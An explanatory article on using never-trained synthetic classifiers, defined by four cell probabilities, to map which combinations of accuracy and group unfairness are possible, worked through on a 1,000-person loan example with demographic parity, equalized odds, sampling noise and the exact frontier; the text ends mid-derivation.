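# Simulating the range of accuracy and fairness with synthetic classifiers that are never trained

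## Accuracy, group fairness and the question the simulation answers

A binary classifier assigns each person in a data set a yes or a no, such as whether they are likely to repay a loan. Its accuracy is the share of people for whom the assignment matches the recorded outcome. Group fairness measures compare the classifier's results across groups, such as men and women, and on many data sets improving one of these measures lowers accuracy. A synthetic classifier is a tool for studying that conflict. It is a short list of probabilities, one for each combination of recorded outcome and group, that set how often the prediction is positive. It is never trained and doesn't use income, age or any other feature. Researchers can score many such lists to study which pairs of accuracy and unfairness are possible, whatever the model, when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other by a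 known amount.

Training many models to find the range of accuracy and fairness, the obvious alternative to simulation, works badly. A model trained under a fairness constraint yields a single pair of accuracy and unfairness, and Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, estimate that a good curve requires training hundreds of models, if not thousands. The resulting curve also depends on the training method and the test sample. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated the same model on two draws of test data from COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants whose labels record reoffending, and got two different curves. At accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one looked worse than the other only because of sampling error. A third curve, from a poorly trained model, really was worse. Without the confidence intervals that they go on to construct, a reader of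 the plot could not tell sampling error from poor training.

More careful training does not remove the problem. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study linear models that must serve two groups at once, and point out that any model estimated from a finite sample falls short of the best one for the whole population. Estimation error may also raise one group's prediction error while lowering the other's. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, illustrate the practical difficulty with an engineer who has to build a loan model that meets a regulator's fairness requirement. If every method she tries fails, she still does not know whether she chose poor methods or whether no model could meet the requirement on her data.

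Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, distinguish aleatoric discrimination, which is inherent in the data distribution, from epistemic discrimination, which comes from decisions made while building the model. They measure the epistemic part as the distance between a model's accuracy under a fairness constraint and the best accuracy possible with perfect knowledge of the distribution. This limit must therefore be known beforehand, from a source other than the model being tested. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, used synthetic classifiers to show such limits without any training.

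### One data set and one classifier

Take 1,000 people who received loans. The label, *y*, is 1 for those who repaid and 0 for those who did not. The sensitive attribute, *z*, splits them into two groups of 500. In group 1 the base rate, meaning the share with label 1, is 0.7, and in group 0 it is 0.3. Label and group together sort everyone into four cells:

| | Group 1 (*z* = 1) | Group 0 (*z* = 0) | Both groups |
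|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 (*y* = 1) | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Label 0 (*y* = 0) | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Now suppose a classifier predicts repayment for some of these people and default for the rest. A confusion matrix sorts its predictions into right and wrong ones of each kind, and a comparison of groups needs one matrix per group:

| | Predicted 1 | Predicted 0 |
|---|---|---|
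| Group 1, label 1 | 315 true positives (TP) | 35 false negatives (FN) |
| Group 1, label 0 | 60 false positives (FP) | 90 true negatives (TN) |
| Group 0, label 1 | 90 true positives | 60 false negatives |
| Group 0, label 0 | 105 false positives | 245 true negatives |

Kim and colleagues call this stack of matrices the fairness-confusion tensor, and show that most group fairness measures in the literature are simple functions of its eight counts. Each row must add up to the size of its cell (315 + 35 = 350, for example), so for a given dataset the counts depend on only four numbers, the share of each cell that gets a positive prediction. Here those shares are 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. A list of four probabilities can therefore stand in for a model, because two classifiers with the same four shares have the same accuracy and the same score on every one of these measures, even if one is a neural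 network and the other predicts by flipping weighted coins.

### The measures

Accuracy adds up the correct predictions in both groups and divides by everyone:

accuracy = (TP₁ + TN₁ + TP₀ + TN₀) / N = (315 + 90 + 90 + 245) / 1,000 = 0.74

The fairness measures use three rates, calculated separately for each group. The selection rate is the share of a group's members for whom the classifier predicts 1. The true positive rate is that share among members with label 1, and the false positive rate is that share among members with label 0.

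| Rate | Formula | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / group size | 375/500 = 0.75 | 195/500 = 0.39 | 0.36 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 315/350 = 0.90 | 90/150 = 0.60 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 60/150 = 0.40 | 105/350 = 0.30 | 0.10 |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. With ŷ for the prediction, the condition is

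Pr(ŷ = 1 | *z* = 1) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | *z* = 0)

and the example misses it by 0.36. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

Pr(ŷ = 1 | *y*, *z* = 1) = Pr(ŷ = 1 | *y*, *z* = 0), for *y* = 1 and for *y* = 0

The two gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, but a plot can show only one number. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the user guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, uses the larger gap, so the equalized odds gap is 0.30.

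The two criteria are easy to confuse, but when base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still select the groups at different rates. A group's selection rate is the average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by its base rate. For group 1, this gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If both groups had a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, equalized odds would hold exactly, but the selection rates would be 0.72 and 0.48 because a larger share of group 1 has label 1. Even a perfect classifier, which always satisfies equalized odds, selects 0.7 of one group and 0.3 of the other.

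Neither criterion is universally accepted as a definition of fairness. Demographic parity ignores the labels. In a textbook example that Fairlearn repeats, a company satisfies it by picking applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, at the same rate. Equalized odds treats the labels as correct, so equal error rates may mean little if past injustice shaped those labels. Accuracy relies on the same labels, so a map of accuracy against unfairness is only as trustworthy as they are.

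### Two ways of scoring unfairness

The gaps above are differences between groups. A second convention measures the largest distance between any group's rate and the pooled rate, which is computed over everyone at once. In the example, the pooled selection rate is 570/1,000 = 0.57. Group 1's rate is 0.18 above it and group 0's is 0.18 below, so the second convention gives 0.18 where the first gives 0.36 for the same predictions. Anyone comparing plots from different papers therefore needs to know which convention each paper uses.

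For demographic parity the conversion is exact. Write *w*₁ and *w*₀ for the two groups' shares of the population and *s*₁ and *s*₀ for their selection rates. The pooled rate is *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₀*s*₀, and subtracting it from each group's own rate gives

distance of group 1 from the pooled rate = *w*₀ × |*s*₁ − *s*₀|

distance of group 0 from the pooled rate = *w*₁ × |*s*₁ − *s*₀|

The pooled rate lies closer to the larger group's rate, so each group's distance from it depends on the other group's size. The largest deviation is therefore the gap times the larger group's share, or exactly half the gap when the groups are equal in size. With 900 people in group 1 and 100 in group 0, and the same selection rates of 0.75 and 0.39, it would be 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.324. This is close to the full gap of 0.36, so the choice of convention would hardly matter.

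Both conventions are widely used. Taufiq and colleagues measure demographic parity by the difference between groups. Fairlearn's demographic parity function also does this by default, with deviation from the overall rate as an option. The constraints in Fairlearn's training algorithms instead limit deviations from the overall rate, and Fairlearn's *Reductions* warns that a bound set there allows a difference between groups of up to twice its value. Roh and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their propositions bound the difference between groups, while their simulation plots and results tables show the largest deviation from the overall rate. If the groups are of equal size, a gap of 0.2 in one of the propositions corresponds to a height of 0.1 on the demographic parity plot.

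For equalized odds, the deviations depend on each group's share of the people with a given label. Group 1 makes up 0.7 of the 500 people with label 1. The pooled true positive rate is 405/500 = 0.81, and group 0's rate of 0.60 is 0.21 below it, which is 0.7 times the gap of 0.30 between the groups rather than half of it. Among people with label 0, the larger share is again 0.7 and the largest deviation is 0.07, so the equalized odds score is 0.21 under the second convention. The example classifier therefore does worse on demographic parity when measured by differences between groups (0.36 against 0.30), but worse on equalized odds when measured by deviations (0.21 against 0.18). Roh and colleagues take the larger of the two scores when they examine both criteria together, so the convention can determine which criterion their combined number reflects.

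The word "gap", without qualification, means the difference between groups.

### Label-group correlation and the frontier

How hard the conflict between accuracy and demographic parity bites depends on how closely label and group go together. Roh and colleagues measure this with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which has a simple form when both variables can only be 0 or 1. Write *p*₁₁ for the share of all people who have label 1 and belong to group 1, *p*₁₀ for the share with label 1 in group 0, and *p*₀₁ and *p*₀₀ for the matching shares with label 0. With *b* for the overall base rate and *w*₁ and *w*₀ for the group shares as before, the coefficient is

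ρ = (*p*₁₁*p*₀₀ − *p*₁₀*p*₀₁) / √[*b*(1 − *b*) *w*₁*w*₀]

Using only the example's four cells, the calculation is (0.35 × 0.35 − 0.15 × 0.15) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4.

The difference in base rates is also 0.4 here because the groups and the labels are both split evenly. Roh and colleagues prove that the correlation is proportional to the difference in base rates as long as the group sizes and the overall base rate stay the same. The factor is √[*w*₁*w*₀ / (*b*(1 − *b*))], which equals 1 when both splits are even. If group 1 has 900 people and group 0 has 100, with base rates still at 0.7 and 0.3, the correlation drops to about 0.25. Correlation is therefore convenient to vary in a simulation that fixes the group sizes and overall base rate, but it is a poor basis for comparing two data sets whose group sizes differ.

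The frontier is the best accuracy possible at each permitted level of unfairness. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, similarly define their "fairness frontier" as the smallest loss of performance that a required level of fairness imposes. Taufiq and colleagues describe the curve as the least unfairness possible at each level of accuracy. Fallah and colleagues use the word slightly differently. Their axes are the two groups' prediction errors, and they define unfairness as the difference between those errors. A model is on their frontier if no other model improves on it in one respect without doing worse in another. In the loan example the error rates are 0.19 and 0.33, so unfairness in their sense would be 0.14, a third number for the same predictions.

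A frontier also depends on which classifiers are eligible. A synthetic classifier sets its probabilities by cell, so its predictions depend directly on the group and on the label, which a lender is trying to predict. Fallah and colleagues note that a common reading of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out separate models for separate groups. The frontier with labels known is the best that synthetic classifiers can do, and the frontier for given features is the best that predictions can do with only the information a real model has. The frontier for given features can never lie above the frontier with labels known, because every real model has some share of positive predictions in each of the four cells, and a synthetic classifier can copy those shares. A real model may be unable to copy a synthetic classifier's shares, because no lender has a feature that picks out exactly the 350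 people in group 1 who will repay.

Five kinds of evidence help locate these two frontiers. Random simulation, the method of Roh and colleagues, plots synthetic classifiers and shows the region they fill. Exact theory derives the edge of that region with algebra. Exhaustive counting goes through every confusion matrix that a finite data set allows, which also shows how many different outcomes share each point on the plot. The first three use known labels. Calculation from real scores instead uses estimates of how likely each person is to have label 1, and works out the best that predictions based on them could do. Trained models show how close actual fairness methods come to the frontiers.

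## How synthetic classifiers are generated and what they showed

Drawing classifiers at random takes only labels, groups and a random number generator. Roh and colleagues, who presented their work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023, used it to check a theoretical result of their own. If the group sizes and the overall base rate stay fixed, they argue, a higher label-group correlation worsens the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. An appendix to their February 2023 preprint describes the simulation in one paragraph, which amounts to these steps:

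1. Fix a correlation between label and group.
2. Create 1,000 people with that correlation. Each person is just a label and a group.
3. Choose a probability of a positive prediction for each of the four cells.
4. Draw a prediction for every person, using the probability for that person's cell.
5. Compute accuracy and unfairness from the labels, groups and predictions.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for many classifiers and plot a point for each.
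7. Start again with a different correlation.

In pseudocode:

```
for rho in correlations:
    people = 1,000 pairs (y, z) with correlation rho
    for each synthetic classifier:
        q = four probabilities, one per cell (y, z)
        for each person i:
            u = random number between 0 and 1
            prediction[i] = 1 if u < q[y[i], z[i]] else 0
        plot (accuracy, unfairness) in the colour for rho
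```

Roh and colleagues do not spell out how they set the correlation in step 2, but the formula for ρ can be run backwards. With overall base rate *b* and group shares *w*₁ and *w*₀, the share of people who have label 1 and belong to group 1 must be

*p*₁₁ = *b* *w*₁ + ρ √[*b*(1 − *b*) *w*₁*w*₀]

and the other three cells follow by subtraction. When labels and groups both split evenly, this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ. A correlation of 0.4 gives 0.35, or 350 people out of 1,000, which is the loan data set. Some correlations are out of reach. If 900 of the 1,000 people belong to group 1 and half of all labels are 1, no correlation above 1/3 is possible, because *p*₁₁ would have to exceed the overall base rate.

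### One classifier by hand

For the same loan data, a classifier could predict repayment with probability 0.9 for repayers and 0.3 for defaulters in group 1, and 0.6 for repayers and 0.1 for defaulters in group 0. Multiplying each cell's size by its probability gives the expected number of positive predictions in that cell.

| Cell | People | Probability | Predicted 1 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
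| Group 1, label 1 | 350 | 0.9 | 315 | 315 |
| Group 1, label 0 | 150 | 0.3 | 45 | 105 |
| Group 0, label 1 | 150 | 0.6 | 90 | 90 |
| Group 0, label 0 | 350 | 0.1 | 35 | 315 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 485 | 825 |

Accuracy is 0.825. The selection rates are 360/500 = 0.72 and 125/500 = 0.25, a gap of 0.47. The true positive rates differ by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the false positive rates by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The equalized odds gap is the larger of these two differences, 0.3.

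The earlier example classifier had the same true positive rates but higher false positive rates, 0.4 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0. Lowering those rates raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.825 and left the equalized odds gap at 0.3, but increased the demographic parity gap from 0.36 to 0.47. The gap grew because most of the false positives removed were in group 0, where they had raised the selection rate.

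Roh and colleagues draw a prediction for each person, so the counts vary around their expected values. In a typical run, this classifier would approve between 309 and 321 of the 350 repayers in group 1, and its accuracy would be within about 0.011 of 0.825.

### What the plots show

In the resulting plots, accuracy runs along the horizontal axis and unfairness up the vertical axis, so the best classifiers are at the bottom right. Each plot overlays two clouds of points, blue dots for a data set with low label-group correlation and red crosses for one with high correlation. Roh and colleagues score demographic parity alone in the left plot. In the right plot they take the larger of the demographic parity and equalized odds scores. In both, the low-correlation cloud comes closer to the bottom right. (A few extra markers concern classifiers that move from one correlation to another after training.)

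They tested equalized odds on its own with trained models rather than simulating it. On this criterion, the perfect classifier reaches the bottom right corner at any correlation.

The effect of correlation is easiest to see by keeping the classifier and changing the data. Suppose the base rates in the loan example are 0.55 and 0.45 rather than 0.7 and 0.3, which lowers the correlation from 0.4 to 0.1. The perfect classifier still has an accuracy of 1, and its selection-rate gap falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The classifier worked out above changes like this:

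| | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.825 | 0.788 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.470 | 0.305 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Demographic parity, largest deviation | 0.235 | 0.153 |
| Equalized odds, largest deviation | 0.210 | 0.165 |

A lower correlation raises the highest accuracy a classifier can reach at a given level of unfairness, but individual classifiers can still become less accurate, as this one does.

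The last two rows affect how to read the right plot. True and false positive rates are calculated separately for each true label, so changing the base rates leaves the gap between groups at 0.3. Roh and colleagues instead score the largest deviation from the pooled rate, which falls from 0.21 to 0.165 because the people with each label are now split more evenly between the groups. So where equalized odds determines the combined score, some of the distance between the two clouds comes from this way of scoring. The left plot doesn't have this problem as long as both data sets have the same group sizes.

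Roh and colleagues write that they generated enough classifiers "to show the full range of possible performances". They don't state in their appendix how many that was, how they chose the four probabilities or which two correlations they plotted. The direction of the result doesn't depend on these details, since algebra gives the same answer for demographic parity. But they affect where the visible edge of a cloud falls, so reading a number off it would be risky.

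### Choosing the probabilities

The obvious choice is to draw each of the four probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. It is a poor way to find a frontier. Write *q* for the probability of a positive prediction, with the label first and the group second in the subscript. Accuracy in the loan data is then

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.35(*q*₁₁ − *q*₀₀) + 0.15(*q*₁₀ − *q*₀₁)

A classifier has to be accurate in all four cells at once to score well, and four independent draws seldom cooperate. Most land in the middle, with a mean accuracy of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.16. To exceed 0.9, the four error rates, weighted by cell size, must add up to less than 0.1. The chance of that is the volume of a small corner of a four-dimensional cube:

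0.1⁴ / (4! × 0.35 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.35) ≈ 0.0015

About 0.15% of uniform draws therefore exceed 90% accuracy. Ten thousand draws would yield about 15 such classifiers, and only about one above 95%, because halving the permitted error divides the chance by 16. Uniform draws are just as sparse at the fair end of the frontier. A classifier can reach an accuracy of 0.8 with no selection-rate gap, but only about 0.13% of uniform draws combine a gap of at most 0.05 with an accuracy of at least 0.75.

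Half of the draws also produce classifiers that do worse than a coin flip, but each can be converted into a better one with no extra computation by replacing every probability *q* with 1 − *q*. This turns an accuracy of 0.3 into 0.7 and leaves the size of every gap unchanged.

The best classifiers have most of their probabilities at 0 or 1, so it works better to generate extreme probabilities more often. If each probability is set to 0 a quarter of the time, set to 1 a quarter of the time and drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 otherwise, about 3.1% of the classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, roughly twenty times as many as before.

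A grid avoids luck altogether. Eleven levels per cell (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) give 11⁴ = 14,641 classifiers, including the perfect one, and 67 of them exceed 90% accuracy. That is 0.46%, three times the share among uniform draws, because a grid includes the edges of the cube. But a grid can miss a particular point badly. The signed selection-rate gap in the loan data is

gap = 0.7(*q*₁₁ − *q*₀₀) − 0.3(*q*₁₀ − *q*₀₁)

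and for this to equal zero, the two differences in brackets must be in the ratio 3 to 7. With probabilities in tenths, the best match is 0.3 and 0.7, which gives an accuracy of only 0.71. The true maximum of 0.8 requires 3/7 and 1. A coarser grid in sevenths, with eight levels and 4,096 classifiers, hits it exactly. Anyone who uses the finer grid should look at a band of small gaps rather than at zero itself. At a gap of 0.05 the grid in tenths already contains a classifier with an accuracy of 0.825, the best possible there.

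The design that needs the least computation uses only the 16 deterministic classifiers, which give everyone in a cell the same prediction. They include the perfect classifier, its exact opposite, the two that give everyone the same answer, and the one that predicts the group, which is 70% accurate with a selection-rate gap of 1. Only four have no selection-rate gap, and all four are 50% accurate, so the 16 points alone reveal little about fairness. However, accuracy and the signed selection-rate gap are both weighted sums of the four probabilities, so every other classifier falls on or inside the outline formed by joining the outermost points with straight lines. This makes an exact frontier possible for demographic parity. Equalized odds needs more care because its score is the larger of two absolute gaps.

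For four cells, a grid plus the 16 corners is hard to improve on, and extra random draws mainly make the picture look fuller. The density of points in any one place has no bearing on real models. The middle is dense because averages of uniform numbers cluster there, and a different sampling rule would cover the same region with a different density.

### Sampling noise

Step 4 adds randomness of its own. Suppose every probability is 0.5, so that the classifier flips a fair coin for each of the 1,000 people. Its true positive rate gap is zero. In any one run, though, heads will not come up equally often among the 350 repayers in group 1 and the 150 in group 0. The difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of

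√(0.25/350 + 0.25/150) ≈ 0.049

Positive and negative differences would cancel over many runs, but an unfairness score uses their absolute values. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.04. The false positive rate gap behaves the same way. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the true positive rate gap and the false positive rate gap, so it averages about 0.055. The selection-rate gap compares two groups of 500 people and averages about 0.025.

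Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, study this effect in fairness audits. They list six summary measures of how much a model's performance varies across groups and find that all six overstate it. One of the six, the largest distance between any group's rate and the average of the group rates, is closely related to the score that Roh and colleagues plot. For measures built on absolute values the proof rests on Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. For the variance of the group rates, they can state the size of the error exactly:

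expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

With two groups, the variance is half the squared gap. In the coin-flip example the true variance is zero and the average squared standard error is 0.0012, so the squared gap averages 0.0024, the square of 0.049.

Lum and colleagues tested the measures without a model by drawing a binomial count for each group at a known true rate. A synthetic classifier draws the predictions in each cell the same way. Most of the error in measured gaps comes from small groups. If the 1,000 people in the loan example split 900 to 100, with base rates still at 0.7 and 0.3, group 0 has only 30 repayers, and the coin-flip classifier's average measured true positive rate gap rises from 0.04 to 0.075.

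An auditor who sees only a sample has to correct for this. One method is to subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance and replace any negative result with zero. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces this method to Cochran in 1954. Replacing negative results with zero brings back a little upward bias when the groups are truly equal. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds more noise, and Lum and colleagues propose a "double-corrected" estimator that subtracts both sources of noise. On Adult, a standard data set of personal incomes, the measured disparities between groups were statistically significant before the correction but not after it.

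A simulation has an easier way out, because whoever runs it knows the true probabilities. Skip the random draws and multiply each cell's size by its probability, as in the hand-worked table. The inner loop of the pseudocode becomes:

```
for each cell (y, z):
    positives[y, z] = people[y, z] * q[y, z]
```

The coin-flip classifier then has gaps of exactly zero. The method is also much faster, because scoring the 14,641 classifiers on the grid takes about 59,000 multiplications instead of 14.6 million random draws.

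Noise distorts measured unfairness most when the true unfairness is near zero. The hand-worked classifier has a true positive rate gap of 0.3, about seven standard deviations from zero, so the sign never flips and the measured gap is right on average. The classifier that achieves 80% accuracy with no selection-rate gap approves 3/7 of the repayers in group 1, all of the repayers in group 0 and nobody else. Random draws approve exactly 150 people in group 1, the number that gives a zero gap, only about 4% of the time. In every other run the measured gap is above zero, so a plot of drawn predictions would make perfect fairness look rarer than it is.

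Noise cannot, however, move a point outside the possible range, because the resulting shares in the four cells define another synthetic classifier. The point is correct for those shares, though not for the intended ones. This holds as long as the cell sizes stay fixed. If step 2 also draws the 1,000 people at random, the difference in base rates varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.03, which shifts the edge of the region.

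Random draws are still useful for questions about finite data. A trained model scored on 1,000 test cases also has noise in its measured gaps, and the spread of the randomly drawn predictions shows how large that noise is likely to be.

### Other ways of simulating predictions

Researchers outside fairness simulate predictions for a similar reason, to learn how good a model would have to be before building one. Smet's *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods*, first posted in September 2025 and later revised, considers predictions that feed into a planning problem, such as how many staff to put on call when some may be absent. The user sets a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each class, the simulator draws predictions at those rates, and the planning software calculates how much the resulting errors worsen the plan. With two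 classes, the method needs only two numbers. Smet's data have no sensitive groups, but running the two-class version once for each group, with separate rates, produces the four-probability classifier of Roh and colleagues.

Smet also proves what they leave implicit. The simulated true and false positive rates are unbiased, so they equal the chosen ones on average over repeated draws. The chance of missing a chosen true positive rate by ε or more is at most

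2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

where *n* is the number of people with the label in question. For the 150 repayers in group 0 and an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.94, which is nearly no guarantee. The real chance at a probability of 0.5 is about 0.22. Smet likewise found the bounds loose in experiments with 5,000 repetitions, and found that the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a simulation needs four times as many people to halve it. The theorems do not rescue the fairness scores. Each group's rate is right on average, but the absolute difference between two such rates still averages too high, for the reason Lum and colleagues give.

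A user can also set other quantities that determine the rates. *Data Simulators*, part of the documentation for the Python package glide, describes a function that takes the average of the true labels, the average of some stand-in labels and the correlation between the two sets. If the stand-ins are predictions, these three numbers fix the true and false positive rates. The default values are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, which give a true positive rate of about 0.86 and a false positive rate of about 0.001. With those averages, no correlation above 0.802 is possible, so the default correlation is almost the maximum. Setting the rates directly avoids the risk of choosing an impossible combination, because with two labels every combination of rates is valid.

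Some simulations produce scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. In *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) tested fairness measures for models that predict a quantity, such as an insurance price. They drew 1,000 true values between −10 and 10, assigned each to one of two groups, and made mock predictions by adding random noise that depended on the group. They had built in the unfairness themselves, so they knew what result a good measure should give. One of their measures extends equalized odds to numerical predictions and runs from 0 (fair) to 1. It was about zero when both groups had the same noise, 0.89 when one group's predictions were shifted, and 0.32 when the groups' predictions differed only in spread. Comparing average predictions can miss that last kind of unfairness.

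In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Atif and Giudici (2026) started from trained models instead. They generated 5,000 loan applicants, about 10% of them in a minority group, and made group membership independent of the applicants' features and outcomes. They then fitted four models and added random noise, on the log-odds scale, to the minority's predictions only. For logistic regression, this raised the minority's average prediction error from 0.052 to 0.110.

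Atif and Giudici's own fairness score, which compares how errors accumulate in the two groups, wrongly rose from 0.59 to 0.72, where higher means fairer. It also rose for the other three models. They attribute this to the unequal group sizes. A permutation test, which reshuffles the group labels many times to see how large a difference chance would produce, did detect the damage, with the p-value for logistic regression falling from 0.70 to 0.0009.

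Designs that cover more of the range are less realistic. Adding noise to a fitted model's predictions keeps their link to the features, so the results resemble what a lender might see, but they cover only classifiers close to that model. Four free probabilities cover every possible combination of accuracy and group fairness, including many that no lender could reach. Coverage matters more than realism for mapping the range, while a few cases with a known answer are enough to check a fairness measure. The failure that Atif and Giudici report is a good reason to run such a check with unequal groups before trusting any plot that uses the measure.

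### More groups and more labels

With *G* groups and *K* possible labels there are *G* × *K* cells. In each cell the classifier needs a probability for every possible prediction, and since these add up to 1, *K* − 1 of them are free. The total is

free probabilities = *G* × *K* × (*K* − 1)

which is 4 in the case of two groups and two labels. The number of classifiers to try grows much faster:

| Labels | Groups | Free probabilities | Deterministic classifiers | Grid in tenths |
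|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 14,641 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 64 | 1.8 million |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 729 | 83 billion |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 19,683 | 24 quadrillion |

A full grid is impractical with three or more labels. Uniform random draws also produce a smaller share of highly accurate classifiers as the number of cells grows. With cells of equal size, about 0.11% of draws exceed 90% accuracy when there are four cells, and 0.0065% when there are six. In all four rows, there are still few enough deterministic classifiers to list every one.

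Having more than two labels also complicates the measures. Roh and colleagues define equalized odds as equal accuracy across groups for each true label. With two labels, this is the same as equal true and false positive rates. With three, it is weaker, because a classifier could be equally accurate for both groups and still make different mistakes. For instance, it could send misjudged applicants in one group to manual review and reject those in the other. A simulator that sets only summary rates also leaves the types of mistakes partly unspecified. In Smet's method, the user chooses three true positive rates and three false positive rates for a three-class problem. Some choices are impossible, since every misclassified case is a false positive for another class. Even a feasible choice generally leaves one number undetermined, and that number affects which classes the classifier confuses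 with each other.

Extra groups mainly add noise. Researchers often combine attributes such as race and sex, which creates more groups with fewer people in each. Lum and colleagues point out that some combinations of race and gender in the Adult dataset contain fewer than 50 people. If a classifier selects each person with probability 0.5, ten groups of 50 have identical true selection rates, but the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 0.22 on average.

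## What base rates alone allow: the exact frontier

With two labels and two groups, anyone with a ruler can draw the edge of the simulated cloud exactly. Accuracy and the selection-rate gap are weighted sums of the same four probabilities, so raising one probability always moves a classifier's point in the same direction, whatever the other three are. For this argument the gap keeps its sign. It is group 1's selection rate minus group 0's, and it is negative when the classifier favours group 0. With *b*₁ and *b*₀ for the two groups' base rates and the other symbols as before,

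accuracy = *w*₁[*b*₁*q*₁₁ + (1 − *b*₁)(1 − *q*₀₁)] + *w*₀[*b*₀*q*₁₀ + (1 − *b*₀)(1 − *q*₀₀)]

signed gap = [*b*₁*q*₁₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*q*₀₁] − [*b*₀*q*₁₀ + (1 − *b*₀)*q*₀₀]

In the loan data, with two groups of 500 and base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, each probability has this effect as it rises from 0 to 1:

| Probability of approving | Change in signed gap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers in group 1 | +0.7 | +0.35 |
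| Defaulters in group 1 | +0.3 | −0.15 |
| Repayers in group 0 | −0.3 | +0.15 |
| Defaulters in group 0 | −0.7 | −0.35 |

A classifier that rejects everyone has a gap of 0 and an accuracy of 0.5. Adding some fraction of each of the four moves to that point leads to every other classifier, and points built this way always fill a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Here the moves for group 1's repayers and group 0's defaulters lie along one line, and the other two lie along another. With only two directions left, the polygon is a parallelogram. Its corners are four of the 16 deterministic classifiers:

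| Corner | Signed gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.4 | 1 |
| Approves group 1, rejects group 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Always wrong | −0.4 | 0 |
| Approves group 0, rejects group 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

The parallelogram depends on the groups being equal in size. Changing a group's selection rate changes accuracy in proportion to that group's share of the population, so the sides have slopes of ±*w*₁ and ±*w*₀. With 900 people in one group and 100 in the other, these four slopes all differ, and the polygon has eight corners.

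Unfairness plots show the absolute value of the gap, which folds one half of the polygon onto the other. With accuracy on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, the folded shape for the loan data has a flat bottom from 0.2 to 0.8. It widens to the full range of accuracies at a gap of 0.4, then narrows and splits into two horns above a gap of 0.6. The horns end at accuracies of 0.3 and 0.7. No classifier with a gap of 0.8 has an accuracy between 0.4 and 0.6, because a gap that large requires predictions that mostly follow group membership, which is correlated with repayment. The plots of Roh and colleagues have the same shape at half the height.

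Lowering the correlation from 0.4 to 0.1, with base rates of 0.55 and 0.45, widens the flat bottom to cover accuracies from 0.05 to 0.95. The new shape does not contain the old one, because at a gap of 0.6 the high-correlation data allow accuracies of up to 0.9 and the low-correlation data only up to 0.75. But no one would want a classifier with that gap, since the low-correlation data already allow perfect accuracy at a gap of 0.1.

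### The price of demographic parity

The frontier is the lower right edge of the folded shape. To derive it for any group sizes, start from the perfect classifier, whose gap equals the difference in base rates. Call that difference *d*. To bring the gap down to a permitted level ε, the two selection rates have to move towards each other by a total of *d* − ε. Moving a group's selection rate by one percentage point means changing the prediction for at least 1% of its members, and every one of those predictions was right before. One percent of the smaller group is fewer people, so the cheapest method is to change predictions only there:

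best accuracy = 1 − (smaller group's share) × max(0, *d* − ε)

At a gap of zero, this gives an accuracy of 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80 for the loan data and 0.95 for base rates of 0.55 and 0.45. Each additional 0.1 of permitted gap raises accuracy by 0.05 until the classifier is perfect.

When the groups are equal in size, many different policies share the same point on the frontier. All of these have an accuracy of 0.80 and no selection-rate gap:

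| Change from the perfect classifier | People approved | Error rate, group 1 | Error rate, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 200 repayers in group 1 | 300 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reject 100 repayers in group 1, approve 100 defaulters in group 0 | 500 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Approve 200 defaulters in group 0 | 700 | 0 | 0.4 |

Lenders and applicants would both care about the difference between them. The plot can't show it because accuracy gives the same weight to rejecting someone who would repay and approving someone who would default.

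With 900 people in group 1, 100 in group 0 and the same base rates, only one policy is best. It approves 40 defaulters in group 0 and has an accuracy of 0.96, but all its errors fall on the smaller group, whose error rate is 40%.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a bound that makes this visible. For any predictor, whatever its features and however someone trained it,

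error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 0 ≥ *d* − gap

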